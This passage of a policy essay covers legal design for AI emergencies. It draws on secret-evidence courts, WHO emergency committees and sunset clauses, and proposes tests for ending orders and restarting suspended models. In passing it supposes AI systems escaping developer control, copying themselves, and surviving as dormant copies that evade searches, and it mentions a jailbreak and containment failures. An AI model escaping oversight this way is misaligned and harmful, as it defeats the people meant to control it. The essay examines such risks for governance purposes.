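Cleared advocates are lawyers who are allowed to see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a party who cannot see it. Britain used them in the Belmarsh cases. Their main weakness is that they generally cannot discuss the secret file with the client, who may be the only person able to explain why it is wrong. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

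That rule should be easier to apply to AI than to terrorism. The government could tell the company what the model allegedly did, including the prompts, and keep secret how it found out. If it suspected particular accounts, it could name them to the advocate and one cleared engineer, who would check the company's logs. Little of this would have been needed for the June jailbreak, because Amazon had already given its findings to Anthropic.

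Judges would also need independent technical help. American federal judges can appoint expert witnesses but seldom do, and finding one during an emergency could take the whole week. Most people who understand frontier models work for a developer, a competitor or the government. The court could keep a list of specialists who have already declared their interests and obtained clearance. The secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance has had a similar panel of outside advisers since 2015, which it can consult on technical and other questions. The expert should answer narrow questions that a test can settle, such as whether other models give the same result for the same prompt, and leave legal questions to the judge.

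A company that wins after an order has ended may still get little more than a declaration that it was right. American law generally protects the government from claims for lost business, and the Kill Switch Act offers no compensation. Congress could allow claims where officials had no evidence when they issued the order, which would discourage the worst orders. Paying for every mistaken order would go too far, because an official facing a bill for billions of dollars might wait too long to stop a dangerous model.

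## Should independent experts have to certify the emergency?

Few legislators voting on a renewal or judges reviewing an order can tell whether a model is dangerous. A law could therefore require independent experts to certify an emergency before it begins or continues. How much protection this provides depends on what happens when the experts and officials disagree.

The weakest role for experts is to advise, which leaves the official free to reject their opinion. A stronger role is a veto, which would prevent an emergency from beginning or continuing without their agreement. The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards have this power over the rescue of large depositors. Experts could also have the power to make an official consider a danger by a deadline and give reasons for the decision. In the strongest role, their finding alone would start the emergency.

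Giving experts a veto guards against false alarms but makes missed emergencies more likely. Giving them the power to force a decision does the opposite. Expert advice prevents either error only if officials find it awkward to ignore. The World Health Organization (WHO) has relied on advice of this kind since 2007.

### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which bind its member states, set out the procedure. A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so somebody has to judge whether an outbreak meets it.

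A government must notify WHO of a possible emergency on its territory within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO's head, the Director-General, consults that government and seeks the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the government cannot agree within 48 hours on whether there is an emergency, the process continues anyway. The government can present its case to the committee but cannot ask for a postponement.

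The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a standing roster, sets the agenda and supplies the information. At least one member should be nominated by the affected country. The Director-General alone makes the final decision, but must first consider that country's information, a decision guide annexed to the Regulations, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, travel and trade.

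A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers. Countries do not have to follow them. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they cannot continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO was nevertheless still issuing temporary recommendations on Covid in May 2023, more than three years after declaring that emergency, presumably because it treated each set as new. The emergency itself has no expiry date.

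In 2024 governments agreed amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), that add a higher tier called the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must first find an ordinary international emergency, then determine that a communicable disease is spreading widely across several countries, overloading health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The situation must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The amendments also require the Director-General to disclose who sat on the committee and the evidence behind any recommendations.

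### Ebola, mpox and Covid

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes internal documents about the delay that the Associated Press obtained. On 4 June a WHO scientist reported that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, replied that a declaration would not help control the outbreak and might harm the countries involved. Six days later Briand and other officials warned Chan in a memo that even convening the committee "could be seen as a hostile act".

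The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration and concluded that independent and courageous decision-making had been missing in the early months. Briand defended the delay, saying that an early alert could have had catastrophic economic consequences. The panel's findings give this some support, since nearly a quarter of member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration* reports a WHO spokeswoman's claim that people had misread the leaked documents. That is hard to believe, because one memo advised against even holding a meeting for fear of causing offense.

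The Emergency Committee meets only when the Director-General asks, so it did not cause the delay. A veto would have made no difference in June. A right to force a decision might have helped, but Briand was an expert too, and a committee might have agreed with her.

The panel also suggested an intermediate alert, because WHO could only declare a full emergency or none at all. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued against adding sanctions for countries that impose travel bans and disputed the panel's reading of the Director-General's powers. For example, WHO could already share information with other governments in confidence before any declaration. In the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, governments rejected an "early action alert" and added a higher tier instead. The new tier may help mobilize countries in a pandemic, but it doesn't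 stop a Director-General from declaring an emergency too late.

In 2022 the experts were more reluctant than WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to declare an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox. On 23 June, when WHO had reports of 3,040 cases from 47 countries, the committee advised against a declaration, with 11 members opposed and three in favor, and Tedros agreed. A month later WHO had reports of more than 16,000 cases from 75 countries and territories, and Tedros convened the committee again. Nine members opposed a declaration and six favored it, but Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July.

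It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation. At the press conference, Tedros called himself a "tie-breaker" (WHO 2022). Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies program, argued that Tedros had not gone against the committee because it had reached no consensus. This is a generous description of a 9–6 split, but the rules gave Tedros the decision, and he explained it openly.

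The committee's report, also from WHO, is more useful for designing a certification rule. Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. Opponents pointed to mild illness, early signs of decline in some countries and an unchanged risk assessment. They also feared that a declaration would stigmatize gay and bisexual men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. In their listed reasons, opponents did not directly deny that the outbreak met the definition, and several of those reasons concerned the effects of declaring. The committee had therefore mixed a factual question suited to experts with a political question they have no special authority to answer.

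The emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The decline in cases does not show who was right, because some countries were already reporting improvements when the committee met.

Experts and the Director-General agreed on ending the Covid emergency. In early May 2023 the committee advised a move to long-term management, citing falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity, though it acknowledged uncertainty about how the virus might evolve. Tedros accepted the advice (WHO, 2023). He also planned to call a separate review committee to advise on standing recommendations, which can continue after an emergency ends.

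The table compares what happened with what might have happened if the committee had held more power.

| Committee's power | Ebola, June 2014 | Mpox, July 2022 | Covid, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, as under the Regulations | Nobody asked the committee | Emergency declared despite a 9–6 split against | Director-General accepted advice to end |
| Veto over starting and continuing | Same delay | No emergency | Emergency ends even if the Director-General objects |
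| Power to force a decision | Possibly a declaration two months earlier | Same result, since the Director-General had already taken up the question | Same result |

### Who could certify an AI emergency?

Government AI institutes are the obvious candidates to certify an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the policy institute Chatham House, proposes giving them formal roles in a crisis. The institutes already test models together, and their agreements with developers give them access that other public bodies lack.

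Their independence from government is weaker. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order and would issue every order under the FRONTIER Act. Both the department and Anthropic later cited the center's work in their defense. A certification rule would have required the center to publish its finding before the order could continue, so that Congress could check both accounts. But if the finding went against the order, the center's staff would still have had to contradict their own department.

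Institutes also depend on companies for access to the models they test. A developer that shares its models voluntarily can share less after an unwelcome finding, so a certifier needs a legal right of access. An institute can also cause an incident itself. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that disclosed containment failures in the summer of 2026. An institute should not certify an emergency that began in its own tests.

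Private auditors would add people from outside government. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. These organizations must have suitable expertise and credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law takes effect on 1 January. The same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AI safety groups supported an earlier version of an auditor bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

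The registry could give an emergency law a ready list of qualified people, but neither law was written for emergencies. The SB 813 framework is voluntary, so some developers might have no auditor who knows their systems. An auditor that had already approved a model would have to admit that it may have missed something in order to certify an emergency. Auditors who want more work from developers also have a reason to avoid a reputation for shutting models down. A law could reduce these conflicts of interest by having the government pay for emergency assessments and barring a firm from certifying any model it has already approved.

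Company staff usually know about a problem first, and they have the most to lose by speaking up. California's SB 53 lets both companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Staff should be witnesses rather than certifiers, because their employer can pressure them and they may own its shares. But their reports could oblige a certifier to investigate. The OpenAI team that noticed a problem in May, for example, could have reported it to an outside body.

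A standing independent panel seems best placed to make the final finding, using an institute's tests and evidence from staff and auditors. Finding neutral experts for the panel would be as difficult as finding them for a court. A strict ban on conflicts of interest might exclude nearly everyone who has worked on a recent model, while a loose one could let competitors vote on each other's products. WHO separates members, who give the committee's view, from advisers, who contribute knowledge. Fifteen members and ten advisers took part in the July 2022 meeting, and an ethics officer questioned each of them about conflicts. An AI panel could go further and let people with a financial stake answer technical questions but not vote. The company should be able to nominate one such adviser, much as an affected country nominates a member at WHO.

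Who appoints the panel matters as much as who sits on it. The Director-General of the World Health Organization picks the committee that advises on health emergencies, and a commerce secretary with the same power over an AI panel could choose specialists already known to share the secretary's views. Opposition leaders in the legislature and a national science academy could each appoint some members for fixed terms. Members should get security clearances before any crisis, so that the government cannot delay the clearances to keep evidence from a panel that is critical of it.

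### When the experts disagree

Experts disagree about severe AI risk more than doctors disagree about most diseases, partly because nobody has seen the worst outcomes. When experts are this divided, certification can depend on who happens to be on the panel and how many votes the law requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of qualified experts would certify a particular emergency, and that a panel of nine is chosen from the field at random. A simple majority of the panel would certify it about 73% of the time. If the law required six votes out of nine, the panel would certify it only about 48% of the time, even though most of the field saw an emergency. If only 40% of the field would certify, a simple majority of the panel would still do so about 27% of the time.

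Panel members are not chosen at random, and they influence one another, so the real odds could be better or worse. The example still shows why a veto over the first decision is risky. Evidence is thin and opinions are most divided at that point, so a real emergency could go undeclared because of which nine people were on the panel.

Panel members would disagree less if they answered narrower questions than whether there is an emergency. A law could require them to judge whether a copy of the model is outside its developer's control, whether other available models can do the same thing, and how likely serious harm is if the order ends tomorrow. Members who disagree about the distant future of AI may well agree on the first two. For the third, the panel should publish each member's estimate without names, since an average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one member in ten said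 100% and the rest said 0%. WHO lets members of its review committees attach a dissent to their reports, but its Emergency Committee has to produce only a brief summary.

Expert certification can be quick if the panel already exists. The July 2022 mpox committee met for seven hours, two days before the declaration. When a different strain of mpox spread in 2024, the committee first met on 14 August and Tedros declared an emergency the same day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. A model that is copying itself could still move faster than a panel, so a short first order should not need certification.

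The panel should be able to force the responsible official to decide on a full declaration, but not to block one. Any three members could call a meeting, and if the panel found that the facts met the trigger, the official would have 48 hours to declare an emergency or publish reasons for refusing. If the official declared an emergency against the panel's advice, the legislature and the courts would see that advice when they reviewed the declaration.

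A veto for the panel makes more sense at renewal than at the declaration, because by renewal the panel has had time to test the model and a delay does less harm. Officials could need a majority of the panel to certify that the danger persists before they extend broad powers, such as running a company's systems. To extend the suspension of a single model, they should only have to answer the panel's findings in writing. Governments that want to keep their powers and companies that want their products back will put more pressure on a panel with a veto than on one that only advises. Publishing the findings on the day the panel makes them would leave less time for that pressure to work.

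### Emergencies that cross borders

A dangerous model or a stolen copy can do harm in countries that have no authority over its developer. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules are close to impossible for now. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, and recommend preparing for that moment.

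They mainly propose "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in calm times and sign when a crisis makes them willing. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and put the rest into modules they could match to the crisis. Existing bodies would handle enforcement where possible. The agreements would also include "red lines", agreed levels of unacceptable risk. Crossing one would activate a protocol, such as a duty to share reports of attempts to use AI to design biological weapons.

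Chatham House also recommends emergency back-channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, joint rapid-response teams from allied AI institutes, and joint investigations to establish who or what caused a crisis. At home, governments would prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. This leaves open who certifies that the conditions have been met, which a panel with the power to force a decision could do.

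The precedents support part of this argument. The paper's example of a ready-made text is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments agreed to it, which probably saved time, but no sudden disaster prompted the agreement. On crises, Chatham House compares the 2008 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry attack and Covid. The crash produced lasting new rules because it hurt every major economy at once and finance ministries and central banks already worked together. WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in about a day, led to reforms in Britain but few international ones. During Covid, governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

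Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that AI is closer to Covid than to the financial crash, since an escaped American or Chinese model would give other governments somebody to blame. The incidents of 2026 have not produced an opening either. When Australia learned late of the Medicare breach, it had no international body to complain to. A duty to notify affected governments would have been more useful than a treaty that depends on a larger disaster, and it would be easier to agree on.

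No international body has clear authority to declare an AI emergency. Several could act in part.

| Possible declarer | What it could cover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | An outbreak of disease, whatever its origin, including one that AI helped to cause | It responds to disease and has no power over AI developers |
| Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators | A financial shock that AI causes | It cannot give orders to companies |
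| UN Security Council | Any threat to international peace, with binding force | The United States and China can each veto |
| UN's digital technology office | Any cross-border AI incident | It has no agreed procedure for declaring one |
| Network of national AI institutes | Loss of control, theft or dangerous capabilities | It has no mandate to declare, and China was not a founding member |
| Government of the developer's home country | Whatever its own law allows | It has commercial and military interests in the model |

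In practice the home government decides, as it did in June. That is unlikely to change soon. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations and left WHO in January 2026, so it is very unlikely to let an international official switch off an American model.

An international declaration could still alert governments and prompt them to act, even if it wasn't binding. WHO's recommendations aren't binding, yet after its Ebola declaration the United States said it would send up to 3,000 troops to West Africa, and Britain and France promised clinics. The network of AI institutes is probably the best body to issue an AI declaration, because it has the expertise and some access to models. It could follow WHO's timetable, giving the home government 48 hours to respond to a finding and then publishing an alert with or without its agreement. Participating countries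 would agree in advance on what an alert requires of them, such as searching their cloud providers for copies of a model and sharing what they find.

Automatic publication would also make it harder for officials to delay an alert for fear of seeming hostile, as they did with Ebola. But a home government could still withhold the evidence, and the institutes in the network answer to governments that may not want to offend Washington or Beijing. An alert should therefore be possible with only evidence from victims and cloud companies, such as Hugging Face's records in July.

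## How should an emergency end, and why do many outlast their cause?

WHO's Covid emergency ended because a committee met, judged that the danger had changed and advised the Director-General to declare it over. Many emergency laws don't require such a meeting. An emergency can end in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to act.

| Ending | Who has to act | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
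| Automatic lapse | Nobody | A French state of emergency, after 12 days without an extension | Ends on schedule even if the danger is growing |
| Vote to end it | Legislature | South Korea, December 2024 | Members may be absent, loyal to the government or busy |
| Finding that the trigger is no longer met | An official or a panel of experts | The FRONTIER Act's duty to rescind an order once the danger has passed | Some dangers never clearly pass |
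| Court ruling | A challenger and a judge | Colombia's suspension of an economic emergency in January 2026 | Usually comes late |
| Declarer's own decision | The person who holds the powers | Canada in February 2022 | Nothing forces a decision |

A government that has declared an emergency has a strong reason to delay ending it, because voters will blame it if a disaster follows, but few people will notice if an unnecessary emergency lasts another year.

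### Continue unless stopped, or stop unless renewed

A law has to specify whether an emergency continues or expires if nobody acts. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) contrasted the current American rule, under which an emergency continues unless Congress can override a veto, with a proposed rule under which it would expire unless Congress approved it.

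Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 45 want to keep an emergency, 35 want to end it and 20 would rather not vote on it. If ending the emergency takes 51 votes, it continues, because only 35 members will vote to end it. If renewing it takes 51 votes, it ends with the same members holding the same opinions, because only 45 will vote to renew. If the president vetoes a vote to end the emergency, its opponents need 67 votes to override the veto, and they would fail even if all 20 reluctant members joined them.

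The default also determines which side benefits from delay. If an emergency continues unless stopped, party leaders can prolong it by keeping the question off the agenda, but if it ends unless renewed, they have to hold a vote and win a majority to keep it going.

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the first default, as did Lutnick's June letter. The FRONTIER Act uses the second, since its orders lapse after 90 days, but the official who issued an order can also renew it. Experience under the U.S. National Emergencies Act shows that an expiry date can be a weak limit when the person who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them.

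### The National Emergencies Act and the Chadha ruling

In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. Another was the one Truman declared over Korea, where the fighting had stopped two decades earlier. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end all four and prevent a repeat.

Under the Act, a declaration lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. The Act also required each house of Congress to consider a vote on every emergency every six months, and allowed the two houses to end an emergency by simple majority without the president's signature.

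The Supreme Court removed this last power in 1983, in an immigration case called *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed a visa, and an immigration judge had allowed Chadha to stay. The House of Representatives then voted to overrule the judge, as immigration law allowed a single chamber to do. The Court held that the House could not do this without the Senate and the president. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to match in 1985, which gave the president a veto over attempts to end an emergency.

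Congress has used the amended procedure successfully at least once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid national emergency about a month before the White House planned to end it. For more than 40 years, neither house held any of the six-monthly votes. The Act lets any member force a vote, but a chamber can change its own rules. In March 2025 the House decided that, for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies, the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days, which suspended the deadline that would have forced a vote. In October 2025 Goitein wrote that House leaders had blocked every effort to end President Trump's emergencies.

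The number of emergencies has grown about tenfold since the Senate committee objected to four. The Cato Institute counted 40 in 2022. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later figure of 48, and Issue One counted more than 50. Biden declared 11 in four years, and Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term.

The oldest US national emergency still in effect is the one President Carter declared on 14 November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, extends it into a 48th year, citing relations with Iran that "have not yet normalized" and the continuing work of carrying out the January 1981 agreements.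 This emergency is separate from one declared over Iran in 1995, which the president renewed in March.

Those reasons are true, but they would be equally true of many unfriendly countries. The emergency continues because lasting policies now depend on it. Goitein notes that presidents have treated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as a general power to impose sanctions, and Congress has largely accepted this. Ending the emergency would remove the legal basis for sanctions that both parties may support, so renewing it each November is easier than writing a sanctions law. The same could happen with AI controls if companies and agencies spend years adapting to an emergency order.

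Presidents can also keep an emergency in force after announcing that its cause has ended. Trump declared a border emergency in January 2025 in response to what the declaration called an invasion, and later said the invasion was over. According to Goitein, Trump used the declaration weeks after that to transfer hundreds of miles of border land to the Defense Department.

### Bills to reverse the default

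The main reform bill is the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives. Each new emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it, and would need approval again every year. If an attack or another emergency prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next met.

Congress would approve the emergency and the powers separately. The president would list the statutes to use, and members could strike individual ones. This partly answers the objection to Ackerman's single vote on everything. A resolution could not be filibustered in the Senate, so 41 senators could not end an emergency by blocking the vote. When an emergency ended, the government would have to stop using the powers, return unspent money and end contracts that depended on those powers.

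The bill has support in both parties. In 2024 a House committee passed an earlier version by unanimous voice vote, and a Senate committee passed a companion bill with identical emergency provisions 13 to 1, according to a letter from the Niskanen Center. Neither became law. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced the House bill on 20 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026) lists it as in committee.

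Cohen said in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) that an emergency from the Carter years should not still be in effect. But the bill exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as Carter's does, from its new rules. A loosely worded clause on existing emergencies might be read to cover them, but the exemption is clearer.

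The exemption matters for AI because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the emergency law a president would most likely use if a foreign state stole a model. That emergency could last as long as the one concerning Iran. The Cato Institute would close this gap by ending such declarations after 90 days unless Congress authorized them, and by requiring yearly approval after that.

### A vote the president had to obey

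South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had got into the chamber, some by climbing the perimeter fence while soldiers were entering the building. All 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

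Under American rules, the same vote would have started a much longer process. A second chamber would have had to agree, and the president would then have had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. After a veto, both chambers would have had to vote again.

The Korean rule did not work by itself. Yoon's order banned political activity, and the army had instructions to seize the Assembly. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* credits the crowds outside, the parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces. But the rule probably helped those who hesitated by making clear, from 1 a.m. onward, that the law was against the president.

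Yoon's party also held a minority of the seats, whereas Turkey's parliament, with a majority loyal to the president, repeatedly extended the emergency it had approved in 2016. Everyone in Seoul knew about the soldiers, but an order to an AI company could stay secret for weeks, and legislators can't vote to end an order they don't know about. The legislature should therefore have the power to end every order and receive a copy within a day or so of its being issued.

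### France, 2015 to 2017

French law required Parliament to approve every extension of an emergency beyond the first 12 days, which is the default American reformers want. Parliament still extended the emergency that followed the Paris attacks six times, by between two and about seven months each time.

The police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant, most of them in the first few months. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency's effect seemed to have faded quickly. Officials had also used the emergency powers on people with no link to terrorism, confining some climate activists to their homes during the Paris climate conference.

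On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said in a television interview that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week Parliament had voted to extend the emergency for six more months. The emergency had not prevented the attack, but few politicians now wanted to be responsible for lifting it.

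The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that moved versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The law let officials search homes, close places of worship, set up security zones around events and order terrorism suspects to stay within a town. As safeguards, it limited these powers to preventing terrorism and required a judge to approve each search. Critics, including the state's rights ombudsman, objected that the law made exceptional powers normal.

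The transfer had its own sunset, at the end of 2020. Parliament extended the powers until July 2021 and then made them permanent.

### Do governments honor sunsets?

Governments usually respect expiry dates. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. He threatened to keep control by declaring a national emergency, but Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers this would unlock covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the takeover, and it ended on schedule. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act also expired on schedule, after two years, in March 2022.

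Other sunset clauses delayed permanent laws but did not prevent them. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on terms. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, a week after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law.

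A government can also let one emergency expire and declare another. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary was under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015, first over migration, then Covid, then the war in Ukraine. In May 2022, days before the Covid emergency was due to expire, the government obtained a constitutional amendment to allow the Ukraine emergency.

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how often sunsets fail. They suggest that a sunset works better when the danger visibly fades, as it did with Covid. The threat of terrorism persists, and legislators tend to renew a power rather than risk being blamed for the next attack. They would be in the same position if an AI model were stolen.

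### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney tested whether states of emergency damage democracy, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They identified 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or collapsed, based on ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, which collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. They then used two lists of declared emergencies to compare the risk of decline with and without an emergency, adjusting for factors such as economic development and inequality. They explained the method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

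The first version of *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under an emergency. The second edition put the figure at 75% for the same number of countries and the same years. The change presumably came from the coding or the statistical model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Both figures are relative. If a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, a 75% increase raises it to 3.5%.

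It is harder to establish whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts is more likely to declare an emergency, and a country in violent turmoil may lose its democracy with or without one. Adjusting for income and inequality does not rule out either possibility. The first version's title reflected this problem by comparing emergencies to a fever, a symptom of illness that may also make the patient worse.

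Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds that among established democracies between 1973 and 2018, emergencies over domestic events of human origin were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. This suggests that the legal status of an emergency does not do the damage by itself. Peltz also finds that abuse is less likely where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate the government.

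*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively reaches a similar view, suggesting that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding the growth of the repressive state and making politics more hostile, and less through emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute finds that emergencies played a clearer role, but it studied five countries where democracy had declined in every case, so its findings cannot show how often emergencies leave democracy intact.

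The evidence makes it likely that emergencies speed up a democratic decline already under way, and less likely that they start one in a healthy democracy. Emergencies may also outlast a change of government because, as Lührmann and Rooney argue, opposition leaders who win power have less incentive to give up the extra powers while they are trying to establish control. An order that keeps one chatbot offline gives nobody such powers, but any new government would find it hard to give up control of the most capable models.

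### Ending an AI emergency when the danger remains

Some AI dangers have no natural end, because copies of a stolen or published model persist and people keep what they have learned from it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an international halt to frontier AI development until the field has justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades.

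That may be a reasonable aim for a treaty or a permanent law, but it would be a poor termination clause for an emergency, because nobody has defined a test for justified confidence and the government would decide whether that confidence existed. Barnett and Scher themselves want the legal and technical means for a halt built in advance, which fits ordinary law better than an emergency declaration renewed every year until the 2050s.

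An emergency should therefore end when emergency powers no longer add anything, even if the danger continues. The evidence required by the tests proposed below depends on the kind of emergency.

| Kind of emergency | Test for ending it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System outside its operators' control | Thorough searches find no live copy for a set period, and the developer has closed the route it used | Records from cloud companies, victims and the developer |
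| Large-scale misuse | The developer has repaired the safeguard; if the weights are public, likely targets have had time to protect themselves | Outside attempts to break the repair; progress on defenses |
| Theft of a model | The developer has secured its other models, and the government has warned those at risk | A security audit and a record of warnings |
| Capability judged too dangerous | Safeguards withstand an agreed level of attack | Tests by people who do not work for the developer |

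If the emergency is a theft, the test for ending it includes no condition about the thief, because proof that the thief had deleted the stolen copy would never come.

For an escaped system, the value of a quiet period as evidence depends on how good the search is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a copy survives, and that searchers would have a 20% chance of finding a surviving copy each week. After 12 weeks without a discovery, the chance that a copy survives has fallen to about 6%. If any surviving copy is dormant and searchers would have only a 2% chance of finding it each week, the chance is still about 44%. Three months without a discovery is therefore weak evidence unless the government knows how good its search is, which it could measure by hiding harmless dummy files on participating computers and counting how many the searchers find.

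### Restarting a model in steps

Officials can lift a suspension in stages. In June, Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos before it allowed Fable back to the public. That sequence resulted from private bargaining, but a law could set the stages in advance.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed testing | The developer, government testers and outside specialists | The developer has explained the fault, and the repair passes tests it has not seen before |
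| Named users | Vetted organizations, including security teams | 14 days without a serious incident |
| Limited public release | Everyone, with the riskiest functions switched off | 30 days without a serious incident |
| Normal service | Everyone | The order ends |

Some of the tests have to be new, because a developer can easily train a model to pass the exact test it failed. The developer should also show in a drill that it can detect the fault and shut the model down within a stated time. Comparable models on the market should be able to meet the same standard, because requiring immunity to every jailbreak would amount to a permanent ban on one company.

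Testing alone cannot prove that a model is safe, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If a fault appears in none of n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Three hundred clean trials show that the rate is probably below 1%, and it takes 30,000 to show that it is probably below one in 10,000. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. This is why there are middle stages, in which many people use the model while the developer watches closely.

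When a stage's time is up, the model should move to the next one unless the government produces evidence that it shouldn't. Otherwise a hostile department could leave a company at the second stage for years. After a serious incident, officials should be able to send the model back one stage without restarting the whole process, but this right should expire too, perhaps 90 days after normal service resumes. Lutnick kept an open-ended right to restore the June restrictions, so Anthropic has had to plan around it ever since.

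### Redeclaring the emergency and replacing it with law

A time limit means little if the government can declare the same emergency again the next day. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a president who fails to get Congress's approval could not declare another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of that president's term.

For AI, this would be too strict and too easy to avoid. Suppose Congress refuses to approve an emergency in March because the evidence that a model has escaped is weak, and in June the model starts attacking hospitals. The president could argue that the attacks are new circumstances, but a cautious official might hesitate and a court might disagree. But a president acting in bad faith could copy Hungary and cite a different cause.

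A better rule would use the incident and the systems involved to define what counts as the same emergency. A law that requires a larger majority for each extension would need such a definition too. The government could declare the same emergency once more, for about seven days, if it published significant evidence that it did not have before, or gave that evidence to a court. Anything longer would need the legislature's approval. The bar on repeat declarations should also cover other statutes, so that officials could not replace a lapsed emergency order with an export control letter based on the same facts.

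Where a danger will last for years, the legislature needs a deadline for dealing with it by ordinary law. The renewal timetable discussed earlier would put the vote on that law about six months after the declaration. The date should be fixed in advance. In France, the emergency continued until the new law was ready, so anyone who wanted it to end had a reason to accept the government's terms. If the emergency will end on a known date whatever happens, the government needs the bill at least as much as its critics do.

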